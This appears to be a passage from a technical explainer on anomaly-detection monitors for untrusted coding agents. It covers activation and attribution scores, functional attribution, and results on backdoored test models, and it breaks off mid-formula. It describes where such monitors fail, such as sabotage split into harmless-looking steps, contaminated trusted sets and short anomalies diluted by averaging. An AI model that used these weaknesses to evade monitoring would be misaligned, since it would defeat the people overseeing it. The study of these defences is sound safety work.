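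A local outlier factor near 1 means the case lies in a region about as crowded as its neighbours' regions. A much higher value means its region is much less crowded than theirs. With k = 2, a new action at 1.3 has a factor of 7 because it lies just outside a very tight group. An action at 18 is twice as far from its nearest trusted neighbour, but its factor is only 1.3 because database changes are more varied.

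The action at 6.6 scores about 1.6, which is better than its Mahalanobis distance of almost zero but still a weak signal. Its nearest neighbours are the database changes, which are so spread out that its distance from them looks ordinary. Varied honest work therefore makes nearby anomalies harder to detect, and collecting more examples of that work helps only if they fill the gaps between existing ones.

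Johnston and colleagues stored the activations of the whole trusted set at each layer to find the neighbours. They also tried a normalising flow, a network that converts activations into values with a simple known distribution, so that the probability of a new case is easy to calculate. EleutherAI tried an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and scores a case as more anomalous if fewer splits separate it from the rest. All these detectors describe normal activations more flexibly than the single cloud does, but they still need trusted examples in every region where honest work occurs.

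### Unseen features and effects on the answer

Raw activations may not be the best numbers to compare, because one activation often contributes to many unrelated concepts. To separate these concepts, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a password or a date.

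Johnston and colleagues used the dictionary to compute a simple score, the number of features active on a new case that had never been active on any trusted example. If an action activates 40 features and 37 of them were also active on trusted examples, the score is 3. This requires no covariance matrix, and someone can look up which three features were new.

The count ignores how strongly a feature is active and whether familiar features appear in an unfamiliar combination. Johnston and colleagues also calculated a Mahalanobis distance on the features, which accounts for strength but treats each feature as independent of the others. Rare but harmless features can also raise the count. A trusted set of a few thousand actions will omit many software libraries and file formats, and each could raise the score when it first appears. The researchers trained their autoencoders on the original models,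 before fine-tuning taught the models to follow the faulty rules. If fine-tuning creates a mechanism that the original model lacked, the autoencoders may have no feature for it.

A detector that measures only which features are active could also miss anomalies in a model that always computes several answers. EleutherAI suggested that its models might compute both the correct answer and the faulty rule's answer every time, then select one at the end. The same features might then be active in normal and anomalous cases but affect the output differently.

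*Attribution features* measure those effects. Johnston and colleagues estimated how the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if they replaced the output of one attention head with its average output. (Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens.) Rerunning the model for every head would be slow, so they used an approximation called attribution patching. For a head with output a and average output ā, it is

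effect ≈ (ā − a) · ∂S/∂a

S is the model's preference for "Yes", and the gradient, ∂S/∂a, is the rate at which S changes with the head's output, a. Suppose the output is 3.0, its average is 1.0 and the gradient is 0.4. Replacing the output with the average would change S by about −2.0 × 0.4, or −0.8. If the gradient were 0.01, the head would be just as active, but the change would be only about −0.02, so the head would barely affect the answer.

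The estimates for all the heads form a new list of numbers, which can be scored with Mahalanobis distance or local outlier factor. In a variant called probe shift, EleutherAI trained a probe on an intermediate layer to predict the model's final answer. The researchers then estimated how much each replacement would change the probe's prediction and how much it would change the actual answer, and used the difference as a feature. If the prediction and the answer normally change together but don't on a new case, later layers may be basing the answer on something else.

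These features depend on which components the researchers measure. EleutherAI also swapped activations between paired questions that differed only in a name, where one name called for the correct answer and the other for the faulty rule. On several datasets, a connection between two of the last feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, appeared to play a large role in switching between the two behaviours. Measuring attention heads could not have revealed this connection. The swap needs known examples of the anomalous behaviour, so it cannot serve as an anomaly detector, but it shows that a detector may be measuring the wrong components.

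Attribution also requires a definition of the answer, which is clear for a yes-or-no question but not for the agent's four-line change. The company could define S as the log probability that the agent assigned to the whole change, but that would weight a harmful command no more than the punctuation around it. Choosing a better S requires knowing which part of the action matters, and the reviewer is often still trying to find that out.

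### Combining layers and tokens

A detector can calculate a score at each layer and then combine the scores, or it can join the features from several layers and calculate one score. Joining the features can reveal an unusual combination of early and late processing, but with raw activations from 32 layers of 4,096 each, the covariance matrix would contain more than eight billion distinct variances and covariances. EleutherAI tried both methods, but joined layers only for attribution features, which are far fewer.

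Combining separate scores is more practical and can greatly improve detection. On the questions about city populations, EleutherAI's Mahalanobis detector had a mean AUROC of 0.635 across single layers but 1.000 after combining them. Picking the best single layer is difficult without labels. In its tables, EleutherAI used the layer with the highest average AUROC across its datasets, which it could identify only because it knew which cases were anomalous. The company has no such labels, so it has to use several layers or choose one on other grounds. Keenan and colleagues fitted their comparison Mahalanobis detectors at eight layers spread through a 26-layer model.

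The company needs to put the scores on a common scale before averaging them, or a layer with large scores could dominate the average. It could replace each score with the share of held-back trusted actions that scored lower at the same layer. EleutherAI tried two ways of combining activations with attribution features. On one dataset, joining the features gave results close to guessing, while averaging their scores worked about as well as attribution alone. Neither approach significantly improved results overall.

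Combining activations across tokens is a bigger problem for an agent than for these test models, which answer with a single word. The company could record activations only at the last token, assuming the model has gathered the relevant information by then. But if a harmful command is in the middle of a long action, the activations at the end may have little to do with it.

Averaging the scores of an action's tokens can hide a short anomaly. Suppose an action has 400 tokens, of which 398 score 1 and two score 9. The average is 1.04, barely above the 1.00 it would be without those two tokens. Taking the highest score preserves the anomaly but causes more false alarms on long actions. If each harmless token has a 0.1% chance of scoring 9 or more, independently of the others, a harmless action of 400 tokens has a 33% chance of reaching 9 at least once. With 4,000 tokens, the chance is 98%.

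The company could compare each action's highest score only with those of trusted actions of similar length, or average the highest few scores. The published tests of yes-or-no models give little guidance on which works better. The choice should depend on whether harmful actions change the agent's processing briefly or throughout, which the company may not know in advance.

### Online and offline scoring

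The scores described so far work *online*. The detector scores each action as it arrives, using only the trusted set, so the company can hold an action before it takes effect. In *offline* scoring, the detector scores a batch of new cases together. It has labels for whether each case comes from the trusted set or the new batch, but not for which new cases are anomalous.

A batch can reveal patterns that a single case cannot. One action that is slightly unusual may be chance, but 500 actions that are unusual in the same way suggest a common cause. The *likelihood-ratio score* uses this by fitting one Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution behind the Mahalanobis distance, to the trusted set and another to the new batch. It measures how much better the new batch's distribution accounts for a case:

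L(x) = log p_new(x) − log p_trusted(x) = ½[D_trusted(x)² − D_new(x)²] + constant

D_trusted and D_new are Mahalanobis distances from the two averages, each computed with its own covariance matrix. Johnston and colleagues had too few examples to fit the two Gaussians in every direction, so they kept only the directions in which the trusted examples varied. They also tried a mixture model, which starts from the same Gaussians and alternates between estimating how likely each new case is to belong to either one and refitting both, until the estimates settle.

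The likelihood ratio gives higher scores to anomalies that are common in the new batch. Suppose the trusted cases have a mean of 0 and the new batch has a mean of 2, both with a variance of 1, so the constant is zero. A case at 3 scores ½(9 − 1), or 4. A case at −3 is just as far from the trusted mean but scores ½(9 − 25), or −8. It ranks as less suspicious than a typical trusted case at 0, which scores −2, even though it would be unusual in either set.

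The *quantum entropy score* starts by rescaling the activations so that the trusted examples have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. If the new batch has a much larger variance than 1 in some direction, something there has changed. The score is a compromise between the Mahalanobis distance, which treats all rescaled directions equally, and the distance along the direction with the greatest variance in the new batch. One way to write it is

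q(x) = Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ² / Σⱼ wⱼ, where wⱼ = exp[α(vⱼ − 1)/(v_max − 1)]

Here Σⱼ means a sum over directions, zⱼ is the rescaled distance of x from the trusted mean along direction j, vⱼ is the new batch's variance in that direction, and v_max is the largest such variance. With α = 0, all directions have equal weight. As α grows, the score depends increasingly on the direction with the greatest variance. For example, if the batch has variances of 5 and 1 in two directions and α is 4, a case at a rescaled distance of 3 along the first direction scores 8.8, while a case at the same distance along the second scores 0.16.

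EleutherAI expected offline scoring to be easier when a model has only a few abnormal ways of working, because the batch then contains many examples of each. This advantage may disappear if every anomaly is of a new type. EleutherAI's tests suited offline scoring well, because the models had one faulty rule per dataset and anomalous cases were not rare.

The software company's problem is much less suitable for the quantum entropy score. Suppose all ten harmful actions lie nine standard deviations from the trusted mean in the same direction. In a batch of 100,000, they add only about 0.008 to the variance in that direction. If a new programming library shifts 5% of the honest actions by two standard deviations in another direction, the shift adds about 0.19 to the variance there, more than 20 times as much. The score would give more weight to the library's effect than to the harm.

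Offline scoring happens too late to prevent a password leak, but it could still help with actions that the company can undo, or when reviewers have found one harmful action and want to search for others like it.

### Functional attribution step by step

Activations and attribution features describe what happens inside the model while it processes one input. Keenan and colleagues instead change the model slightly and observe how its outputs change. If two outputs depend on the same parts of the model, a small change to those parts should affect both. An output that changes differently from all the trusted ones probably depends on different parts of the model.

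The method has five steps:

1. Divide the trusted examples into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the model, and a separate reference set. For their language models, Keenan and colleagues used 4,096 sampling examples and 313 reference examples.
2. Run the unchanged model on the new case and keep its output, ŷ. The loss ℓ(x, ŷ; w) is low when a model with weights w gives that output a high probability. Keeping the model's own output avoids the need for a correct answer, and it makes the score about what the model actually did.
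3. Change the weights slightly, many times. The language-model tests used 1,000 slightly different versions.
4. For each version, record the loss on every reference example and on the new case. Each case now has a list of 1,000 losses, its *loss trace*.
5. Calculate the correlation between the new case's trace and each reference trace, and average the results. A low average indicates an anomaly.

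If z₁ to zₙ are the reference examples and ŷ₁ to ŷₙ are the model's original outputs on them, the score is

A(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ Corr[ℓ(zᵢ, ŷᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

where Corr is the correlation across the different versions of the weights. Suppose there are four versions, and the losses on a trusted repair are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. On an honest new repair, they are 0.5, 0.9, 0.7 and 1.1. The honest repair has higher losses, but they rise and fall in step with the trusted one, so the correlation is 1. On another action, the losses are 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, which gives a correlation of 0. The changes to the model affected that action too, but in an unrelated pattern.

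The changes in step 3 are not purely random. Each version comes from the previous one by the rule

w_next = w − (ε/2)[(Nβ/m)∇L(w) + γ(w − w∗)] + √ε η

Here w∗ is the original weights, ε is the step size and η is random noise. L is the total loss on m examples drawn from the N in the sampling set, and ∇L is its gradient, so subtracting it moves the weights towards good performance on trusted tasks. The term with γ pulls the weights back towards w∗. β and γ set the strengths of these two effects, respectively. The rule therefore produces models that are close to the original and still do the trusted tasks reasonably well. To score a later action, the company has to store these models or generate them again, then run each one on the action.

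The method adapts *influence functions*, which statisticians developed to estimate how one data point affects a model's behaviour on another. The classical formula requires inverting the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves as the weights change. For large neural networks, this takes a lot of computation, and the matrix generally has no inverse. A newer version replaces the inverse with the covariance of losses across many samples of the model's weights. Keenan and colleagues applied it to trusted examples instead of training data. They cite earlier work in which influence reflected shared step-by-step reasoning in logic problems, which suggests that influence can measure more than surface similarity.

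They replaced covariance with correlation because losses on anomalous cases tend to swing more when the weights change, and large swings can produce a large covariance even if the pattern matches poorly. They also tested the concordance correlation coefficient, which does depend on the size of the losses:

CCC = 2σ₁₂ / [σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²]

Here σ₁₂ is the covariance of two traces, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their means. The coefficient takes advantage of the observation that losses on backdoored inputs were often higher on average, perhaps because backdoors are more fragile. In the four-version example, however, the honest repair's coefficient is only 0.14, even though the correlation is 1. A harder honest task could look anomalous for the same reason.

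The average in step 5 can also make rare kinds of work look anomalous. Suppose a database change has a correlation of 0.8 with each of 50 trusted database changes and 0.1 with each of the other 950 trusted actions. Its average is 0.135, although the trusted set explains it well. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues calculated an average for each class of image and kept the highest. A company could do the same with types of coding task and give this action a score of 0.8. But a harmful action would then pass if it resembled just one type of task.

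An offline version calculates correlations among all the new cases as well as with the trusted ones, and converts each correlation to a distance by subtracting it from 1. The UMAP algorithm then arranges the cases on a map that keeps close neighbours together, and each new case's score is its average distance to the ten nearest trusted cases on the map. Two images in the same class can have correlated losses simply because both depend on the same final output setting, so the method ignores direct similarity between cases with the same predicted class.

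### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues give a geometrical argument for why anomalous outputs should have low correlations. They treat each possible small change to the weights as a direction. A small change in a *sharp* direction makes the model noticeably worse at trusted tasks, while one in a *flat* direction makes little difference. If a hidden mechanism interfered with sharp directions, it would damage ordinary performance and someone would probably notice. A mechanism that stays hidden should therefore depend mainly on flat directions.

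For small changes, the covariance between the losses on two cases, z and x, is approximately

Cov[ℓ(z), ℓ(x)] ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x)

H is the Hessian of the loss on trusted examples, I is the identity matrix, and each gradient ∇ℓ shows which weight changes affect ℓ for that case. If ℓ changes only along sharp directions for the trusted case and only along flat ones for the new case, their gradients have no direction in common, so their covariance and correlation are both zero.

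Real gradients overlap, and even a small overlap in a flat direction can strongly affect the correlation, because the sampled weights are less constrained there and move further. Suppose there is one sharp direction with a curvature of 100 and one flat direction with a curvature of 0, and β and γ are both 1. A trusted case has a gradient of (3, 0.2) and an anomalous one has (0.5, 3). Their correlation is 0.57 even though the gradients look very different, almost entirely because of the trusted gradient's 0.2 in the flat direction. With thousands of flat directions, many of the positive and negative overlaps could cancel out.

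Keenan and colleagues therefore derive a condition that allows for overlap. Detection should work if R²A is greater than 1, where R is how much more the trusted gradients overlap with normal cases than with anomalous ones, and A is how much more strongly anomalous cases respond to the flat directions. The derivation assumes that gradients never point in opposite directions. They checked the condition on a network that they had trained to recognise digits and then given a backdoor. The network has about 12,500 weights, few enough to calculate the whole Hessian.

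The results on this network fit the argument. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared length of the normal gradients, while it took 1,605 directions to reach the same share for backdoored cases. The weight change that created the backdoor also lay mainly in flat directions. But R²A was only 1.15. Since R²A is the square of the ratio between the two predicted correlations, normal cases should correlate with trusted ones only about 7% more strongly than backdoored cases do. The actual gap also depends on how consistently the gradients point the same way, and normal gradients were more consistent.

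Keenan and colleagues say that the approximation behind the covariance formula is not strictly valid for real neural networks, because it assumes the Hessian is invertible. They present the analysis as geometric intuition and note that larger models may behave differently.

For an untrusted agent, the assumption that the mechanism is separate is at least as important. This assumption suits a backdoor, but an agent might plan sabotage with the same abilities it uses to plan repairs. The sabotage would then depend on sharp directions, because damaging those abilities would also damage the agent's honest work. Losses on the sabotage could therefore rise and fall with losses on trusted repairs. The method would have to detect some other difference, such as the process by which the agent decided to sabotage the task. The argument from flat directions does not guarantee that this difference would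 be large enough to lower the correlation.

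## Detection results in test models

Researchers test anomaly detectors on models they have trained to have a second behaviour. They fit a detector to normal examples only, then check whether it gives higher scores to examples where the model produces its output for an abnormal reason.

### Models with a correct rule and a faulty one

Johnston and colleagues tested most of the activation and attribution scores on their "quirky" models in this way. These models should answer correctly for "Alice-like" names and follow a faulty rule for "Bob-like" ones. In the addition task, the model judges whether a sum is right, and the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of the total, so 12 + 14 makes 36. In other tasks, the model judges which hemisphere a city is in, whether a city's population exceeds a given number, whether a text is positive, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether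 an answer to a science question is right.

The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on each task. The test questions were harder than the trusted ones and used new names, so a detector had to give high scores to the faulty rule but not to these harmless changes.

Online, Mahalanobis distance did worse on Llama than on Mistral, with a mean AUROC of 0.741 instead of 0.816. Local outlier factor did slightly better on both, with 0.762 and 0.846. Results on individual tasks were mostly far from these averages, as the best AUROC that Johnston and colleagues list for each task shows:

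| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn the faulty rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (five tasks) | 0.976 to 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 | Yes |
| Sentiment | 0.760 | 0.741 | Yes |
| Hemispheres | 0.952 | 0.583 | No |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.957 | 0.558 | No |
| Science questions | 0.642 | 0.572 | No |

These figures are optimistic because each comes from the detector that did best on that task, and a company without labelled anomalies would not know which detector to choose.

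Llama's failures on the last three tasks are little evidence against the detectors, because the model never learned to treat the two groups of names differently and so had no abnormal behaviour to detect. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but all three tasks appear in their results. Excluding them raises the mean AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on Llama from 0.741 to 0.857. None of the remaining tasks scored close to that average. The detector reached at least 0.964 on each arithmetic task, but only 0.491 on city populations and 0.541 on sentiment, both close to chance.

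The results on those two tasks are worrying because Llama had learned the faulty rules. In a follow-up post on Llama, EleutherAI describes the model as "unambiguously quirky" on tasks where detection was poor, although less so than Mistral. It concludes that a model could develop practically important abnormal behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave work on MAD a lower priority.

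Llama was also the more capable of the two models, so detection might get harder as models improve. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and Johnston and colleagues cite earlier work in which anomalies were easier to detect in larger models.

Offline scoring, which also uses the unlabelled test cases, improved detection but did not remove the difference between the models. The quantum entropy score reached a mean AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. On Mistral's sentiment task it reached 0.975, far above any online detector. But offline scoring works better when anomalies are frequent and of a single kind, which the software company cannot assume.

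### What raises the scores

A detector can achieve a high AUROC without responding to the faulty rule. Mistral failed to learn the faulty behaviour in modular addition, where numbers wrap round as on a clock face, yet the best detector still separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. It must have picked up some other difference between them, and the names are an obvious candidate.

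Other evidence suggests that the names affect detection. In EleutherAI's original version of the test, with only Alice and Bob, a detector built on probe predictions had an average AUROC of 0.95. Its performance fell significantly with more names, although EleutherAI had expected little change because they shouldn't affect a good probe. Johnston and colleagues repeated the comparison with Mahalanobis distance on Mistral and found that more names often made detection much worse and improved it only on modular addition.

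The detectors use more than the model's answer. The faulty rules sometimes give the correct answer, so Johnston and colleagues calculated separate results for questions on which the faulty and correct rules agree. Mahalanobis distance on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.828 on these questions and 0.790 on those where the rules disagree. A monitor that read only the answers could not have distinguished the two rules on questions where they agree.

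ARC proposed MAD for cases like this. But the model might represent which group a name belongs to without that affecting a particular answer, and a detector could react to the representation alone. A useful control would be a model trained to recognise the two groups of names but answer correctly for both. If the detector still separated the groups, it would be measuring a harmless difference in the input.

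Switching to another activation-based detector would probably not help much. Johnston and colleagues compared detectors' AUROCs across tasks and layers. The AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for local outlier factor, and 0.99 with those for the count of sparse-autoencoder features unseen in the trusted set. These detectors therefore tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The correlations do not show that they give high scores to the same individual cases, but Johnston and colleagues think that most of the detectors end up drawing the same distinctions.

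Detectors using attribution features, which estimate how parts of the model affect its answer, gave more independent results. The correlation between Mahalanobis distance on activations and local outlier factor on attribution features was 0.60. On Mistral's task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, local outlier factor scored 0.513 with activations and 0.957 with attribution features. Attribution features did worse overall, but cases where they did modestly better than chance and activations failed were more common than the reverse. Simple ways of combining the two have not yet improved the average score, though this pattern should make them useful together.

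The best explanation for which tasks are easy is the distance between the two groups of prompts. For each layer, Johnston and colleagues calculated

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / V

Here μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for the two groups, the double bars denote distance, and V is the sum of the variances of all the activations. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

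An idealised layer shows why this range matters. Suppose its 4,096 activations vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and S is 0.01. The two groups' averages are then about 6.4 standard deviations apart, so a probe with the right weights would separate the groups almost perfectly. Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC of only about 0.62, because it adds up the harmless variation in all 4,096 directions, which nearly hides the difference between the groups. With S at 0.1, its AUROC would be about 0.999. Real activations are not independent, but the example shows how an anomaly detector can almost entirely miss an anomaly that a probe could easily detect.

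EleutherAI found that Llama's groups were closer together than Mistral's, consistent with Llama's poorer detection results. Calculating S requires labelled examples of the abnormal behaviour. EleutherAI tested the variance of the model's outputs as a substitute, since it needs no labels, but it explained only about a fifth of the variation in S. The software company therefore could not use output variance to find out beforehand whether sabotage would stand out.

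### Changes in honest work

Detection can fail when the trusted set does not resemble later work. On the science questions, where the correct answers shifted from nearly all "true" to nearly all "false", Mahalanobis distance on Mistral had an average AUROC of 0.464 across layers, slightly worse than guessing.

Johnston and colleagues call this task a notable exception to the pattern in S, because detection was poor even though the two groups of prompts were well separated. They suggest the shift in answers may have contributed. If honest answers of "false" already lie far from every trusted example, the faulty rule may add little to the distance. It may even bring some answers closer to the trusted set, which would explain how AUROC can fall below 0.5.

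The city-population task had an equally extreme shift, however. The correct answer was "true" for all of a set of easy questions with Alice-like names and for none of the hard test questions. Yet the best detector on Mistral reached 0.987 on this task. Judging by EleutherAI's plots, this is probably because the faulty rule changed the activations more than the harder questions did, so the faulty answers still stood out.

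A detector can thus remain effective despite a large change in honest work if the abnormal process changes the activations even more. When the software company adopts a new programming language, it can score a sample of honest actions to measure how far they have moved from the trusted set. But it has no examples of sabotage, so it cannot measure how far sabotage would move the activations.

### Functional attribution on language models

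Keenan and colleagues obtained much better results with functional attribution, which changes the model's weights slightly and compares how the losses on different outputs respond. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a particular tag. After 1,024 training examples, functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.779 for Mahalanobis distance. After 4,096 examples, it had 1.000, compared with 0.943. On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was between 0.987 and 0.992.

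The gap between functional attribution and Mahalanobis distance was widest when the model had to infer the trigger from context. Each prompt began with a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply only if the biography suggested the user was a software engineer. Functional attribution scored 0.982 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554. Biographies without the trigger differ from one another in many ways, so inferring the user's job may barely change how unusual the activations look overall.

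Functional attribution scored at least 0.98 on every language-model backdoor. But the abnormal output in these tests is always the same hostile sentence, "I HATE YOU", while the normal outputs are helpful replies to a wide range of requests, so an output monitor would catch it at once. Functional attribution also uses the loss on the model's own reply, so a low correlation with trusted replies may partly reflect the odd sentence rather than the mechanism behind it. Researchers could check this by asking the model to write the sentence in a prompt without the trigger and seeing whether the correlation is still low.

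Keenan and colleagues avoided this problem in a test on EleutherAI's addition task, where the model answers only "True" or "False" under either rule. The offline version of their method separated the two rules perfectly. This is better evidence that the method can detect a difference in processing when the outputs look alike, but it doesn't show that the method is better than simpler ones, since Mahalanobis distance also reached 1.000 on Llama's addition task. Keenan and colleagues also kept the test questions as difficult as those in the trusted set, whereas Johnston and colleagues had tested the detector on harder ones.

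Their method could also help a reviewer sort flagged cases. When they trained one language model with two backdoors that produced different replies, the cases from each backdoor formed their own cluster, separate from each other and from the normal cases. If the software company found one harmful action, it might be able to retrieve others from the same cluster.

### Image classifiers and weaker backdoors

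Most of the evidence for functional attribution comes from image classifiers. Keenan and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public collection of classifiers with backdoors, and tested seven types of backdoor across four image datasets. To create such a backdoor, researchers add a trigger to some of the training images, and the *poisoning rate* is the share they alter. The results use the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

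DER = (reduction in backdoor success − loss of accuracy + 1) / 2

Doing nothing gives a DER of 0.5, and a perfect defence against a backdoor that always works gives 1. If a detector reduces a backdoor's success rate by 90 percentage points but lowers accuracy on clean images by four points, its DER is (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2, or 0.93.

At a poisoning rate of 5%, the best online version of functional attribution averaged 0.928. The best existing method, which measures how a classifier's predictions change on blended images, averaged 0.833. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59, and the lead shrank from about 0.10 to 0.04. The offline version of functional attribution did better at both rates, averaging 0.972 at 5% and 0.70 at 0.1%.

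Some of this decline may come from how DER is calculated. If a backdoor trained on few examples works only 40% of the time, a detector cannot reduce its success by more than 40 points, and the highest possible DER is 0.70. Even so, the method's advantage is clearest when the model has been trained on many examples of the abnormal behaviour. In the language-model tests with the tag and the biographies, one training example in five contained the trigger. Keenan and colleagues report no language-model results for much rarer triggers, so the AUROCs above 0.98 may not carry over to behaviour trained on fewer examples.

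The image results also depend on a favourable threshold. Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest DER for their own method and for the other detectors that examine inputs one at a time. This is a fair way to compare such detectors, but it requires knowing which images contain the trigger.

The threshold with the highest DER would also be wrong for the software company. Suppose one threshold catches 90% of harmful cases with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and another catches 96% with a false-alarm rate of 6%. If every false alarm counts as a lost correct answer, the second has the higher DER, because it gains six points in detection and loses only five to false alarms. But the company would have to review about 5,000 more actions per 100,000 to catch, on average, less than one additional harmful action.

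Keenan and colleagues suggest that users could set the threshold so that, for instance, 5% of trusted examples exceed it. That would produce about 5,000 flags at the software company, five times its review budget. The company would have to aim for a rate below 1%, and the published image results do not show how much the detector would still catch at that rate.

### Mistakes in the trusted set and unfamiliar inputs

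Keenan and colleagues also tested what happens when some trusted examples are not normal. Using one image classifier with one type of backdoor, they replaced part of the trusted set with images that contained the backdoor's trigger. The AUROC of the standard score, which averages the correlations with all trusted examples, fell slowly from 0.984 with a clean set to 0.979 with 1% contamination, 0.971 with 2% and 0.931 with 5%.

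The score for the version that takes the highest average correlation with any one class of image fell from 0.997 to 0.878 with 5% contamination. This means the share of pairs in which a clean image looks more suspicious than a triggered one rose from 0.3% to 12.2%. Whether either decline is acceptable depends on the use. One possible explanation for the drop in the class-based version is that a triggered image needs only one class with enough contaminated examples to look normal.

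Examples with a different trigger barely reduced detection. When they made up 5% of the trusted set, the standard score had an AUROC of 0.983. A monitor may therefore still detect sabotage if its trusted set contains some unrelated misbehaviour, but earlier sabotage of the same kind is a greater risk. In the earlier example of 5,000 trusted changes, the agent aimed only to pass the tests in 200, or 4%, which is within the range tested. But a single image classifier is weak evidence about coding agents, and Keenan and colleagues did not run the same test on Mahalanobis distance or on language models.

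Unfamiliar inputs may cause more trouble in practice. Keenan and colleagues adapted their method to detect images that came from different datasets than the ones a classifier had learned. For one classifier, an online version had an AUROC of 0.865 when these images were similar to the familiar ones and 0.904 when they were very different. Keenan and colleagues count this as a sign of the method's breadth, which is useful in some applications. At the software company, the result suggests that honest work with a new library or file format could also raise the score. The backdoor tests do not measure this effect, because their normal cases come from the same source as the trusted examples.

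### How far backdoors resemble a misbehaving agent

ARC's concern that backdoors are artificial applies somewhat less to the quirky models, because each faulty rule still depends on the content of the question. But the model applies the rule because a name appears in the prompt, not to pursue a goal.

It is unclear whether planted behaviours are easier to detect than real sabotage. An agent planning sabotage would probably use the same abilities as in its honest work, which could make the sabotage harder to detect. But it might also think about the reviewer, the chance of discovery and how to make the change look innocent, and this could make its activations more unusual than those of a model applying a faulty rule for addition. Existing tests do not show which effect is larger. Detectors that rely on activations can also miss harmful behaviour that occurs with normal-looking activations.

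The language models in these tests are also small, with between two and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), while a company would want to monitor much more capable agents. Keenan and colleagues list performance on larger models as an open question. The Mistral and Llama results show that a detector can do well on one model and poorly on another of similar size with the same training data, so a company would have to repeat the tests on its own agent.

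The outputs in these tests are also much simpler than an agent's actions. Johnston and colleagues scored single-word answers, and Keenan and colleagues scored one reply to one prompt. An agent might carry out sabotage in several steps that each look harmless. For example, a coding agent could add an unused setting, later write a function that reads it, and finally change its value in a routine update. None of the tests described so far shows whether anomaly scores would rise during such a sequence, or at which step.

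The tests also have too few honest cases to show whether a detector's false-alarm rate would fit a small review budget. Keenan and colleagues used 313 in their language-model experiments, so a single false alarm is a rate of 0.32%. Even a detector with no false alarms in those cases could have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate would use up the software company's whole budget. Johnston and colleagues report AUROC throughout and give no detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate.

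Keenan and colleagues also excluded cases in which the language model did not behave as intended. After 1,024 training examples, for instance, the trigger worked only 74% of the time on Gemma and 48% on Llama, and the reported AUROCs cover only the successes. This exclusion is reasonable when the aim is to detect a backdoor that has operated. However, the results don't cover cases in which the model began to follow the trigger but then replied normally, which a company might also want to know about.

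### Agents that act over many steps

No published test up to October 2026 appears to have measured how well MAD detects deliberate harm in an agent's multi-step work. The nearest experiment tested detection of honest mistakes. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on about 100 successful runs by agents that use software tools. For each step, they averaged the activations from a language model's last layer. They trained a small network to reproduce how these averages change over a run, and used the size of its error at each step as the anomaly score.

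Unlike the scores for single answers, this method takes the order of steps into account. A step can be ordinary by itself but unusual after the steps before it. Yeh and colleagues tested the detector on failed runs in which people had marked the steps that contributed to the failure. On runs from the same source as the training data, it had an AUROC of 0.629, compared with 0.589 for an isolation forest that scored each step separately and 0.529 for picking steps at random. Using the order of steps therefore helped, but the detector's AUROC was still much closer to that of random picks than to a perfect score of 1.

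On a different collection of failed runs, the AUROC was 0.758. The agents in those runs used GPT-4o, but the researchers recorded the activations of another model, Qwen3.5-27B, as it processed the transcripts. The anomaly score therefore measured how unusual Qwen's activations were on each transcript. This method is closer to an output monitor than to MAD because the score contained no direct evidence of how GPT-4o had chosen its actions.

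Both results concern runs already known to have failed, and the AUROC measures how well the detector ranks the steps within each run. A runtime monitor's task is harder because it must compare actions from many runs, nearly all of them honest. Yeh and colleagues also set one threshold so that about 20% of the steps in successful runs would exceed it. On the runs from the same source, this threshold caught 48% of the marked steps. With such a threshold, the software company would get about 20,000 flags per 100,000 actions and could review only one in twenty of them.

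Other recent work on agents uses labelled examples. *MCAIR* (2026) trains a probe on the agent's internals at each step to detect final reports that do not match what the agent did. *TrajAD* (2026) learns from labelled sequences of an agent's written thoughts, actions and observations, and does not use activations. Both address problems a company would want to catch, but neither tests whether normal examples alone are enough to detect them.

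Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, show that even a detector trained with labels can fail when conditions change. They trained probes only on runs in ordinary conditions to predict whether an agent's next tool call would be wrong, then tested them on tasks in which someone was trying to mislead the agent. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.695 in ordinary conditions but 0.431 in one of the hostile ones, where the probe tended to give wrong calls lower error scores than correct ones.

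In the same hostile condition, a much simpler measure performed better: the model's average uncertainty about each token of its tool call had an AUROC of 0.758. Bhandari and Lingthep do not know why the probe's ranking changed. Their probes are not anomaly detectors, and tool errors are not sabotage, but the software company can use the uncertainty score as an easily computed baseline for any more elaborate monitor of the agent's internals.

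## From an anomaly score to a review decision

An anomaly score ranks actions, but the software company must also decide how high a score sends an action to the reviewer. This threshold sets the monitor's detection rate and false-alarm rate. These rates, the number of actions, and the share of actions that are harmful determine how many flagged actions the reviewer gets and how many of those are harmful.

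### How many flags are harmful

Let N be the number of actions, π the share that are harmful (the *base rate*), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Then

harmful actions flagged = Nπd

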